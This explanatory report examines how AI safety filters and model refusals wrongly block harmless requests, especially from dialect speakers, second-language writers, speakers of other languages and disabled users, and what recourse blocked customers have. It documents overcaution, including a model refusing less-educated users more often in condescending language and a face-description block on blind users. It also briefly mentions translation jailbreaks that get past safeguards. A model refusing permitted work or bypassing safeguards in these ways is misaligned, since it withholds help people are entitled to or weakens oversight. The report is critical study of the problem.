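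The gap between stated identities is harder to dismiss because the introductions differed by only one word. After adjusting for differences between the sentences, the researchers estimated that Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail for a user who said they were Black than for one who said they were White.

An older study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), found similar differences in GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with an invented user's introduction, and the model refused Asian-American users more often than those of other ethnic groups. These users stated their identity and didn't write in dialect, so the study is only indirect evidence about dialect speakers.

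### People who write imperfect English

The best-known evidence on second-language writers also concerns model refusals. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. It put a short description of the user before each question, and repeated the test without one for comparison.

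| Model | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers | Refusals with no description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Almost 11% | 3.61% |
| GPT-4 | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83% | 1.95% |

Claude 3 Opus refused about one question in nine for these users, compared with one in 28 when given no information about the user. The other two models showed no increase. The researchers also found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. In one reply, it declined because the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It had answered some of the refused questions correctly for other users, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the refusals.

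All three models come from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them several times, so the study doesn't show that current Claude models do this. The study also changed only the description of the user, not the questions, so a person who makes grammatical mistakes but doesn't mention their background or education might have received different treatment. A filter that never sees a description of the user couldn't discriminate in this way, though one that checks the whole conversation could.

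The closest available evidence on how filters treat imperfect English comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment with typing errors. The errors made almost no difference to NSFW-T or OpenAI's moderation tool, but they raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate from 3.8% to between 6% and 9%. An image service that used LatentGuard might therefore block harmless requests from poor spellers about twice as often as those from other people.

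Random typing errors are a poor substitute for second-language writing because learners also choose different words. Someone might ask a chatbot how to "kill" a child's fever or how to "attack" a rash, where a native speaker would write "bring down" or "treat". These words are more likely than a misspelling to resemble harmful examples. Researchers could test for this by collecting real questions from second-language writers, having native speakers rewrite them without changing the meaning, and comparing how often a filter blocks each version.

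Even if second-language writers are blocked only as often as other writers, each block may burden them more. As the Cursor users' experience showed, the usual remedy is to reword the request or explain it more fully, which could take a fluent writer one minute and a learner ten. A learner may also not know which word sounded alarming, and could easily blame their English for a block that had nothing to do with it.

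### People who write in other languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems distinguish hateful from harmless text in eleven languages. They used published sets of test sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked. Each language had about 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to criticise it, and about 140 hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. A system that relied on alarming words would tend to get both kinds wrong.

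The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models: the small and large versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, which was trained in 17 languages.

Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each of five systems scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one in eleven languages. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They compared these rates with the accuracy of individual native speakers, who had labelled the same sentences when the test sets were made. The systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 comparisons. The shortfall ranged from 6 to 55 percentage points.

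The four exceptions don't show that the systems work well. Three were in French, where native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, which scored five points lower than the native speakers, a gap just small enough to be due to chance.

The table shows how often the two larger guard models made each kind of error.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
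|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The rates at which each model flagged harmless sentences varied between languages by no more than chance would produce, so in this test people writing in other languages didn't clearly face more wrongful blocks than English writers. The amount of hate the models missed varied widely between languages.

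Both models flagged harmless sentences least often in Hindi, but this was because they flagged fewer Hindi sentences of any kind. The test sentences were in Latin letters, as in much informal Hindi online, and the models seem to have interpreted them poorly. The word list is an extreme case, because its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script and matched none of the test sentences. It had a 0% false-positive rate but missed every hateful sentence. If a company published only false-positive rates by language, the users its filter serves worst could appear to be the best served.

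The safety filter PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language tested, and it missed more hateful sentences in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Native speakers classified the same Arabic sentences as harmless or hateful with 86% accuracy.

A larger model didn't solve the problem. In nine of the languages, Qwen3Guard's larger version ranked sentences much better than the smaller one, averaging 81% compared with 65%. But in Arabic the larger version scored only 59%, compared with 55% for the smaller one, and in Hindi both scored 54%.

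The test was limited because its sentences followed templates and the guard models were built to check requests to an AI model, not to moderate hate speech. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour online and could benefit from the paper's argument that filters should recognise what a message does instead of which words it contains. The test data and code are public, so other researchers can check the numbers. The results support the claim that current open filters rely too much on wording, but they don't show that Tuteliq's approach would do better, because the authors didn't test it.

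Qwen3Guard looks better in another Arabic test, *SalamahBench* (2026). It agreed with human experts on 84.7% of 1,440 AI-written answers across six varieties of Arabic, compared with 65.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 59.0% for PolyGuard. Openly dangerous answers are probably easier to recognise than subtle hate, which could explain the better result. The percentages count both missed harm and false alarms as errors, so they don't measure how often the filters would block a harmless answer.

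African languages have much less training data than most of the eleven languages above. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu, with around 1,000 prompts per language, about half of them harmless. Nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53% or lower, which is close to what guessing would achieve.

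Meta's Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless ones. A Hausa speaker could therefore face many wrongful blocks on one service and almost none on another, depending on which guard model the deployer chose. General-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made far fewer errors of both kinds when Azime and colleagues asked them to classify the prompts. These results don't cover the filters that the companies run around their models.

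People writing in African languages may be harmed more by poor answers than by blocks. Azime and colleagues had another model grade the language quality of answers. The open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 74 out of 100 in English but 8 in the African languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99 and 86. Some answers were too garbled or incomplete to be of any help. A company that counted only blocks and refusals would miss these failures.

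Most of the evidence on deployed commercial filters comes from tests of OpenAI's moderation tool. Kim and colleagues found that it flagged 0.4% of harmless image requests in standard German and 0.3% in Bavarian, and about 0.2% in both standard and Egyptian Arabic. It caught fewer harmful requests in the regional varieties. In Bavarian it caught 24%, compared with 32% in standard German.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, also found almost no false positives when they tested the tool on prompts in 13 language settings. But the tool caught at most 1% of the harmful prompts. They had based the prompts on rules in regional AI laws and guidelines, many of which OpenAI probably didn't design the tool to enforce. On six other multilingual benchmarks, the tool did much better, with an average F1 score of 0.57. The tool probably seldom blocks people who write in other languages by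 mistake, but a deployer who needed to catch more harm might replace it with a stricter filter that blocks these writers more often.

### Why changing the threshold isn't enough

Companies have a good reason to want stricter filters in some languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data. According to Sabadin and colleagues, this raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. A provider could respond by lowering the threshold for blocking requests in those languages, but the filter might then block many legitimate requests too.

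The larger Qwen3Guard model ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless one 84% of the time in English and 59% of the time in Arabic. If its scores for each kind of sentence follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of the hateful sentences in each language would also flag about 45% of the harmless ones in English and about 83% in Arabic. These are difficult test sentences, so the rates for everyday requests would be much lower, but Arabic speakers would still be at a disadvantage.

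Better training can reduce both wrongful blocks and missed harm. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, drawing equally from each dialect during training cut the average gap from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points without any new examples. Results varied so much between runs, however, that the size of the improvement is uncertain. Azime and colleagues trained small filters on English and African-language examples, and the filters performed about as well as some models up to 30 times larger. Small filters are cheap to run, so the main expense would be paying native speakers to write and check the examples. A provider could spread that cost across all its customers, whereas wrongful blocks affect the people whose language the filter handles badly.

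## What do wrongful blocks cost disabled users?

A wrongful block often harms a disabled person more than it harms other users, because they may not be able to easily find the answer elsewhere or retype the question. It is less clear whether filters also block disabled people more often. Older toxicity filters rated sentences as more toxic when they mentioned a disability, but there is little evidence about the filters providers use today.

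These two effects can occur separately. A filter that treats everyone's requests alike can still harm a blind user more than a sighted user if only the blind user relies on an AI model to read the post.

### Mentions of disability and toxicity scores

*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) ran short sentences through Perspective, one of the commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues later tested on hate speech.

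| Sentence | Toxicity score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a filter using these scores would have blocked only the last sentence.

The effect was much smaller in ordinary writing. Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with phrases for disabled people. Phrases that published guidelines recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by 0.007 on average, while phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. An increase of 0.007 would rarely push a sentence over a threshold. The short sentences in the table may have scored so high because they contained little besides the disability.

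The likely cause is that the filters rely on surface features, which also makes some filters react to dialect. In a large set of online comments, annotators labelled 21% of those mentioning mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often. *Automated Ableism* (2023) tested four tools that rate how positive a text is and two that rate toxicity, and found significant bias in all six.

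More recent studies have tested whether language models can recognise prejudice against disabled people. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on prejudice against autistic people. The models recognised language about autism but often missed what made a comment offensive, because they tended to match keywords and misread the context. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) found better results with GPT-4o. Disabled participants agreed with the model's comments on ableist language as often as with those from trained members of the disability community, and they preferred the model's comments.

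Neither study measured how often a filter blocks harmless requests, so they don't show whether newer filters have the fault that Hutchinson and colleagues found.

### Questions about one's own body and care

Many disabled people have more reason than others to ask about medicines, symptoms and intimate care. A self-harm filter might block someone in recovery who wants help explaining old scars to a doctor, and a sexual-content filter might block a question about sex after a spinal injury. These examples are invented, but filters have made similar errors with medical text. At a London hospital trust, a violence filter blocked patients' notes.

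Even a low block rate adds up for someone who asks often. Claude Opus 5 returned nothing for 1.6% of the mental-health conversations in HealthBench-Psych. At that rate, a person would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one empty reply over five such conversations, and about a 55% chance over 50.

In an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 people, one sighted participant with a physical disability wanted "virtually any photo described without AI telling me there is adult content" (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026, *Innovation for Access*). The participant accepted parental controls but wanted to be able to choose. The comment doesn't identify the app or show whether a filter or the model declined the request.

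A deployer can sometimes remove this kind of restriction. Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers and offers an AI tool, Be My AI, that describes photos. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles, 2025) reproduces the tool's standing instructions, which allow the model to describe adult content. Such an instruction can change what the model will do, but it may not affect a separate filter.

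Providers have more reason to be cautious about medicine. One participant in the foundation's survey asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of ointment, and it told them to chew four tablets twice a day. Blind users were also more likely than sighted users to report that a mistaken description had hurt them (21% compared with 9%). A refusal would have been safer in the ointment case, but the person still wouldn't have known what the label said.

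Some users also object to filters on tone. In *False Positive Trigger / Context-Blindness in Safety Layer*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who identifies as autistic and as having ADHD describes asking Gemini to play a rude character from a science-fiction series. The user finds blunt language less tiring than the usual politeness. According to the post, Gemini played the character until a safety filter stopped the session over insults such as "hairless ape". This is one person's account, and their diagnosis of the fault may be wrong.

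### The loss of face descriptions in 2023

The best-documented case of a safeguard affecting disabled people involves descriptions of faces in photographs. In March 2023, Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI, which used an OpenAI model to describe images. By July, the app had stopped describing faces to some testers. *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald, describes how this happened to Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand. The app told him it had obscured the faces for privacy reasons. He thought he should have the same information as a sighted person.

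David Redmond, a blind writer and podcaster, recalls that in September the app went from blurring faces to blocking every image that contained one. A user who wanted to know about the lake behind a friend, or the words on the friend's shirt, got nothing. By then, Be My AI had about 16,000 testers, who requested 25,000 descriptions a day. If the block applied to all the testers and one photo in ten included a face, it would have stopped 2,500 descriptions a day.

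Be My Eyes responded on 18 September with a public statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It argued that blind people need basic descriptions of faces to check their own appearance and enjoy family photos. It distinguished these descriptions from identifying people by name, which it agreed raised complicated legal issues.

OpenAI had several reasons for the restriction. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data, and a person in the background of a photo has not given it. OpenAI also worried that the model would misjudge someone's gender or emotions, or misidentify a stranger as someone famous. These concerns were realistic. Redmond writes that the tool once told him a person's name without his asking.

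Most of these reasons apply to naming people or guessing at their traits. They don't justify refusing to describe someone's hair colour, let alone the whole photo. The September block therefore went much further than safety required. Most of the harm fell on people who couldn't look at the picture themselves, but some fell on Be My Eyes. Redmond describes furious arguments in Facebook groups, where users blamed the company, although the model belonged to OpenAI.

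Face descriptions returned the morning after the statement. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) announced that the company was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone. This was an exception for one deployer's product. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify people, and it refused more than 98% of them in the company's tests.

Be My AI now seems to describe faces routinely, and its 2025 instructions don't restrict this. In *'AI mirrors' changing the way blind people see themselves* (2026), a BBC article reprinted by The Financial Express, a blind writer describes sending the app photos every morning to check her skin. Neither Be My Eyes nor OpenAI appears to have published a current policy on face descriptions, so users can't easily tell whether they might lose the feature again.

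### Letters and labels that a model won't read

Other deployers may not have received the same exception. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues built a photo-description app on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it to 20 blind or low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024. The app declined most requests to describe people. One participant couldn't find out a person's gender or eye colour, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance without difficulty. The researchers gave the model no special instructions about faces, which could also explain why the app behaved differently from Be My AI.

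Participants asked 549 questions that their photos contained enough information to answer, and the app declined 59 of them (11%). It declined 18% of requests to read text (28 of 156) and 8% of all other questions (31 of 393). It usually declined to read text because it treated the content as sensitive. It was also inconsistent, refusing to read the details on one participant's letter but transcribing another's in full, including salary payments. One participant got a description of a man only because they mistyped the request as "Discord a man there".

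Most of these were model refusals, not filter blocks, and the study had no sighted comparison group. A sighted person who sent the same photo would probably have received the same refusal, but could have read the letter anyway.

Blind and low-vision people also use AI descriptions more often. In the foundation's survey, 51% of blind and low-vision users did so at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. If a model declined 18% of requests to read text, someone who made one such request a day would be refused about five times a month, while someone who made one a month would be refused about twice a year.

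The usual alternative is to ask someone else, which can mean giving up privacy. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) lists prescriptions, pregnancy tests and financial documents among the private things blind people photograph. In the survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would rather have an AI tool than a human read sensitive material if the tool didn't save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users preferred the AI if the images went to a technology company. A privacy safeguard that stops an AI tool from reading a bank letter may therefore force a blind user to show the letter to a neighbour.

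Removing refusals alone wouldn't solve the problem. GPT-4o gave false information in 22% of its responses, about twice as often as it declined, and some of the errors concerned medicine doses. An app that confidently misreads a dose can do more harm than one that declines to read it. Newer models may make fewer errors and decline less often.

Very few studies measure deployed filters with disabled participants. The diary study comes closest, but it covered only one older model and 20 people, all experienced users of such apps. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had to build their own app because commercial ones such as Be My AI don't let researchers collect usage data. None of the research described here gives a deployed filter's false-positive rate for disabled people.

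### Blocked answers and screen readers

A screen reader is software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. It presents text in sequence, so a blind user can't glance at the page to see what has changed. The screen reader announces new text automatically only if the developer has marked that part of the page for announcement.

A cut-off answer is hard to interpret through a screen reader. Suppose the patient with the bleeding wound is blind. The screen reader reads "Press firmly on the dressing for ten minutes" and stops. The silence could mean the answer is complete, the model is still writing, the connection has failed or a filter has blocked the rest. A sighted patient might notice a warning icon or a change of colour, but neither helps a blind patient unless the developer has added a text label.

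A withdrawn answer can be worse. If an app follows Anthropic's advice to discard partial text, a sighted user will see the words disappear, but a blind user might return to check the ten-minute instruction and find it gone, with no explanation. On a braille display, the line could vanish while they were still reading it.

Deployers can avoid most of this by showing an answer only after the filter has checked all of it. Everyone waits longer, but users receive either a full answer or a clear notice. If an app shows text as the model writes it, the developer should put a written notice directly after the last sentence and mark it so that screen readers announce it. An app that switches to a fallback model should announce that as well.

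These problems follow from how screen readers work, and tests with blind users would show how often they occur. The apps may already be hard to use. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) reports that Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed blind people about AI tools and found significant barriers to navigating ChatGPT's interface. A block is worse for someone who struggles to find the "retry" button than for someone who sees it immediately.

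### The cost of typing a question again

Retyping a 60-word question takes 12 minutes for a person who types five words a minute, compared with a minute and a half for someone who types 40.

Some people write even more slowly than that. *Telling tales*, a paper on communication aids for people with speech disabilities, gives typical speeds for several methods. With direct selection, the user points at each letter or word. With scanning, the device highlights the options in turn, and the user presses a switch to choose one. A review, *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, gives the same speeds and counts eye-gaze systems as direct selection.

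| Method | Words a minute | Time to retype 60 words |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, in the example above | 40 | 1.5 minutes |
| Communication aid with word prediction or abbreviations | 12–18 | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Direct selection, including eye gaze | 8–10 | 6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Scanning | 2 | 30 minutes |

Newer aids may be faster. *Multi-stage gaze-controlled virtual keyboard using eye tracking* cites speeds of 15 to 30 words a minute for practised users of virtual keyboards, though it isn't clear how many of those users were disabled. An estimated 5 million Americans need communication aids, according to *Ability-based Keyboards for Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, but not all of them write this slowly.

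If blocks are rare, the total time lost is small even for the slowest writers. A filter that wrongly blocks one question in 2,000 would make a person who uses scanning spend 30 minutes retyping for every 1,000 hours of writing. Everyone else would lose the same share of their writing time. But the 30 minutes come all at once, and pressing a switch for that long may use up the energy a person has for writing that day.

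The time lost grows quickly when the first retry fails. The Cursor user who got past a filter by writing a paragraph about the project could probably write it in a few minutes. A 40-word explanation takes one minute to write at 40 words a minute and 20 minutes at two words a minute. A slow writer may reasonably give up, and a company that looked only at its logs might conclude that the person no longer needed an answer.

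Much of this extra work is avoidable. If the app keeps the blocked question in the text box instead of clearing it, the user can change one word rather than retype all 60. The deployer's design therefore matters as much here as the provider's filter. Telling the user which word or file caused the block would help even more, although providers may worry that attackers would use the same information.

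### Short messages and misheard speech

The way some disabled people enter text could also trigger filters. This is plausible but untested, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

People who write slowly tend to leave words out. Someone with arthritis might type "how many tablets max", where a faster typist would name the medicine and mention what the doctor advised. The short version gives a filter less evidence that the question is harmless. Hutchinson and colleagues' results weakly support this idea, because mentioning a disability raised scores far more in their five-word sentences than in ordinary Reddit comments. To test it, researchers could collect real messages from people who use communication aids, ask the writers to expand them, and compare how often a filter blocks each version.

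Speech recognition could also put alarming words into a harmless request. One participant in the foundation's survey reported that automatic captions had shown a colleague using a racial slur she hadn't said. Another found that captions were very poor at transcribing speech generated by some communication aids. If dictation software made a similar mistake in a question to a chatbot, a filter might block the question because of a word the user never said. A blind user might not discover the error without listening to the whole message again.

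Filters could also end up in communication aids, some of which already use AI to predict what a person is typing. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* tested one such system for people with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis. If a provider's filter checked the text in such a system, a wrongful block could stop a person from using it to say a sentence aloud, such as an angry remark to a friend or a description of suicidal thoughts to a nurse. The person could still spell the sentence out letter by letter, but only at eight to ten words a minute with eye gaze.

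## What recourse does a blocked customer have?

A user whose request is wrongly blocked can usually complain but rarely has a right to a decision on that request. Some professionals can apply for looser filters if they prove who they are and what they do. The law offers little help with a single block, though it sometimes helps people reach a human or challenge a suspended account.

### Feedback, support tickets and appeals

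A feedback button lets a user report a block, but nobody has to reply, whereas an appeal asks a person to review the decision. Anthropic offers ordinary Fable users the feedback button and asks them to use it when a block seems unrelated to the subjects its filters cover or when the filters repeatedly block their legitimate work. The company uses these reports to narrow its filters, so a report may help later users more than the person who sent it.

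Anthropic offers customers it has already vetted something closer to an appeal. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic approval email that a customer posted online, warns that approved users may still see blocks on legitimate work. They should first check that they are signed in to the approved account and that the programme doesn't prohibit their activity. They can then fill in a form, and staff will review the block. The email sets no deadline for the review.

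OpenAI tells members of its cybersecurity programme to contact its support team if a clearly defensive request is blocked. It asks them to include the exact error, the model's name, the request's ID number and time, and a short description of the task with confidential details removed. A company's engineers can find all this in their records. A patient using a clinic's chatbot would probably not know which provider's model it runs on, so only the clinic could make an effective complaint.

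Deployers may also have to wait for help. Mujtaba, whose medical-booking app kept refusing ordinary requests, asked for an investigation on Microsoft's forum on 14 April 2026. A member of the public replied after five days and a Microsoft moderator after six. The moderator offered to look at the blocked prompts privately and suggested looser filtering, but that is only available to enterprise customers Microsoft approves, so a small business might not qualify. This is one case on a public forum, and customers with paid support may get faster answers.

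Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many complaints it receives about blocks, how long it takes to answer them or how often it agrees with the user. Reviewing appeals might not take long for a narrow filter. The filter in the earlier example blocked about 590 of a million requests. If users appealed one in ten of those blocks and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about five hours. With the same assumptions, reviews for a broad filter that blocked 50,000 of a million requests would take more than 400 hours. Attackers could also appeal, and might learn something from the answers.

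### Getting from a chatbot to a person

A customer-service chatbot transfers a blocked conversation to a human agent only if the deployer's software is set to escalate blocks. If the software escalates only in response to phrases such as "speak to an agent", a customer who receives a blank reply may not know that they can ask for one.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees banks and lenders, estimated in its 2023 report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It reported that some customers had complained of "doom loops", in which the chatbot repeated unhelpful answers and gave them no way to reach a person. The report didn't separate safety filters from other causes, and most of the chatbots it covered were simpler than today's. But a filter could easily create such a loop, because a customer who repeats a blocked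 question will usually be blocked again.

A good handover would also pass the blocked question to the agent so that the customer doesn't have to retype it, which matters most for people who write slowly. The clinic could show its telephone number beside every blocked reply, so that the patient with the bleeding wound could call even when no agent was available in the chat.

### The cybersecurity programmes

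Security professionals can also turn to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Daybreak, previously called Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosen the cybersecurity filters for people the companies have vetted. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's description of Daybreak.

| Level of access | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
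| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, reviewing code |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research |

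An individual applying to Anthropic needs a paid plan and a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it has certain security controls. Higher levels of access have stricter requirements. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify for Red Team access if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work. A newer firm cannot qualify this way, even if its staff are excellent.

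Individuals who apply to OpenAI for trusted cyber access must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is signing in. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone instead. Applicants must be at least 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region.

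Approval can also remove fewer restrictions than the applicant expects. OpenAI limits individuals to Daybreak Blue, which leaves the standard safeguards in place on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. An independent researcher could therefore buy the key, pass every check and still see the same blocks on those models. Anthropic's Defense access does cover its most capable cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In both programmes, an organisation's administrators usually have to turn on access, so an employee may still be blocked after approval.

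#### How long it takes, and what happens after a rejection

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, although Red Team reviews are currently taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized access, where it reviews each organisation with the US government. It doesn't give average decision times. In the October version of the same page, Anthropic aimed to send every applicant a decision or a request for more information within seven business days, so only the Defense target has become shorter.

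Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it, and applicants can try again only if the application page offers that option. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes being rejected after passing the identity check. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person immediately. A support employee replied that OpenAI's programme allowed no retries or appeals.

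The researcher suspected a bug, which OpenAI didn't confirm, but OpenAI has acknowledged that a fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would get their access back. A user who did nothing wrong may therefore lose access because of the provider's mistake and have to reapply to regain it.

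#### Who the programmes leave out

Anthropic deliberately excludes some applicants. In October it said it might reject an organisation whose main business isn't defence against attacks, whose identity it can't confirm, or whose customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. The laws of the country where the organisation operates could also be a reason for rejection. A legitimate company could fail several of these criteria through no fault of its own.

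Deployers' customers are probably the largest group left out. OpenAI forbids members from using Daybreak in products for outside users and directs businesses that offer such products to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service. It accepts businesses whose own staff use Claude and deliver finished work, and some products whose users can't instruct the model directly. It doesn't yet accept products in which customers write their own prompts. A business that sells a security chatbot therefore can't pass its approval on to its customers.

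Users of some coding tools can apply through the tool, but its maker may take little responsibility for the result. Cursor explains in *Cyber Safeguards* that only an organisation's administrators can apply and that it isn't responsible for tracking applications. A June copy of Cursor's documentation, hosted on Tech Dev Notes (2026), adds that any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic and that Cursor takes on none of the programme's obligations, so a customer who pays Cursor must resolve the block with Anthropic.

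#### Data retention

Applicants usually have to let the provider keep their data. Anthropic requires this so that it can look for misuse, but makes an exception for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. For Mythos, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default retention period as 30 days. After that, Anthropic deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. A mistaken flag could lead Anthropic to keep a customer's data for longer.

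Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check identity documents, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep the documents but had not disclosed the period when the article appeared in June 2026.

### Access for life scientists

A cybersecurity approval doesn't loosen the biology filters, so a company that does both kinds of work has to apply twice. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters that allow more biology. Anthropic had promised professional biologists a route like this in August. A vaccine researcher can now seek approval instead of rewording each question. Someone with only an occasional virology question may find an application too much trouble.

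*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their scientists and take responsibility for vetting them, much as banks check new customers. Automatic checks on the model's output and patterns of use would continue afterwards. This could spare a university scientist from sending a passport to every provider, but an independent researcher would have nobody to vouch for them.

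NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, takes a similar approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The framework matches the strictness of the checks to the risk of the tool and proposes criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. Published criteria would at least let a rejected scientist see what to change.

### The argument over who must prove what

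The case for these programmes is that an identity check gives the provider information that a request's words don't contain. Suppose one in 1,000 people sending a certain dual-use request is an attacker. If a programme accepts 80% of the legitimate users and 5% of the attackers, about one in 16,000 accepted users will be an attacker. The provider could then answer accepted users while still blocking everyone else.

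OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that the checks won't prevent all misuse, but argues that, together with its other safeguards, they let the company offer riskier abilities to more defenders. This seems right if the alternative is blocking everyone. However, the fifth of legitimate users rejected in the example are still blocked, as are all those who never applied.

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on the techtipsy blog, puts the opposing case. An engineer asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in their own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days, handing over a passport and allowing data retention to get permission to protect a product they already controlled. The post argues that criminals use models without such safeguards. The engineer eventually confirmed and fixed the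 fault with GLM 5.3, an open model hosted in the European Union.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Anthropic's target for Defense applications is now two days, and some customers can keep their exemption from data retention. But two days is a long wait for a one-line fix. Anthropic also lists patching known issues among the tasks that need no approval, so the block may have been a mistake even under its own rules. In that case, the engineer needed a quick way to correct one error, and the company offered a background check instead. The point about criminals is strongest for work that open models can do, as in this case, and weaker for attacks that only the most capable restricted models could help with.

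### Laws on moderation and automated decisions

Few laws mention AI filters specifically. The table shows when the main laws took effect and who would usually have to answer a complaint.

| Law | Applies since | Who would usually answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | February 2024 in full | The platform that restricts a user's content |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Whoever decides why and how to use the personal data |
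| European Accessibility Act | June 2025 | The business selling the service |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | October 2010 for most duties | The business or public body serving the user |
| US Americans with Disabilities Act | 1992 for businesses | The business or public body serving the user |
| EU rules on distance sales of financial services | June 2026 | The financial company |
| Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025 | December 2025, with a year to adapt | The company serving the customer |

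The Digital Services Act looks like the most promising source of recourse at first. A hosting service, which stores information for its users, must give reasons when it restricts their content or suspends their accounts for breaking the law or its terms. Online platforms, which also distribute users' content to the public, must give users at least six months to complain and can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to software. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

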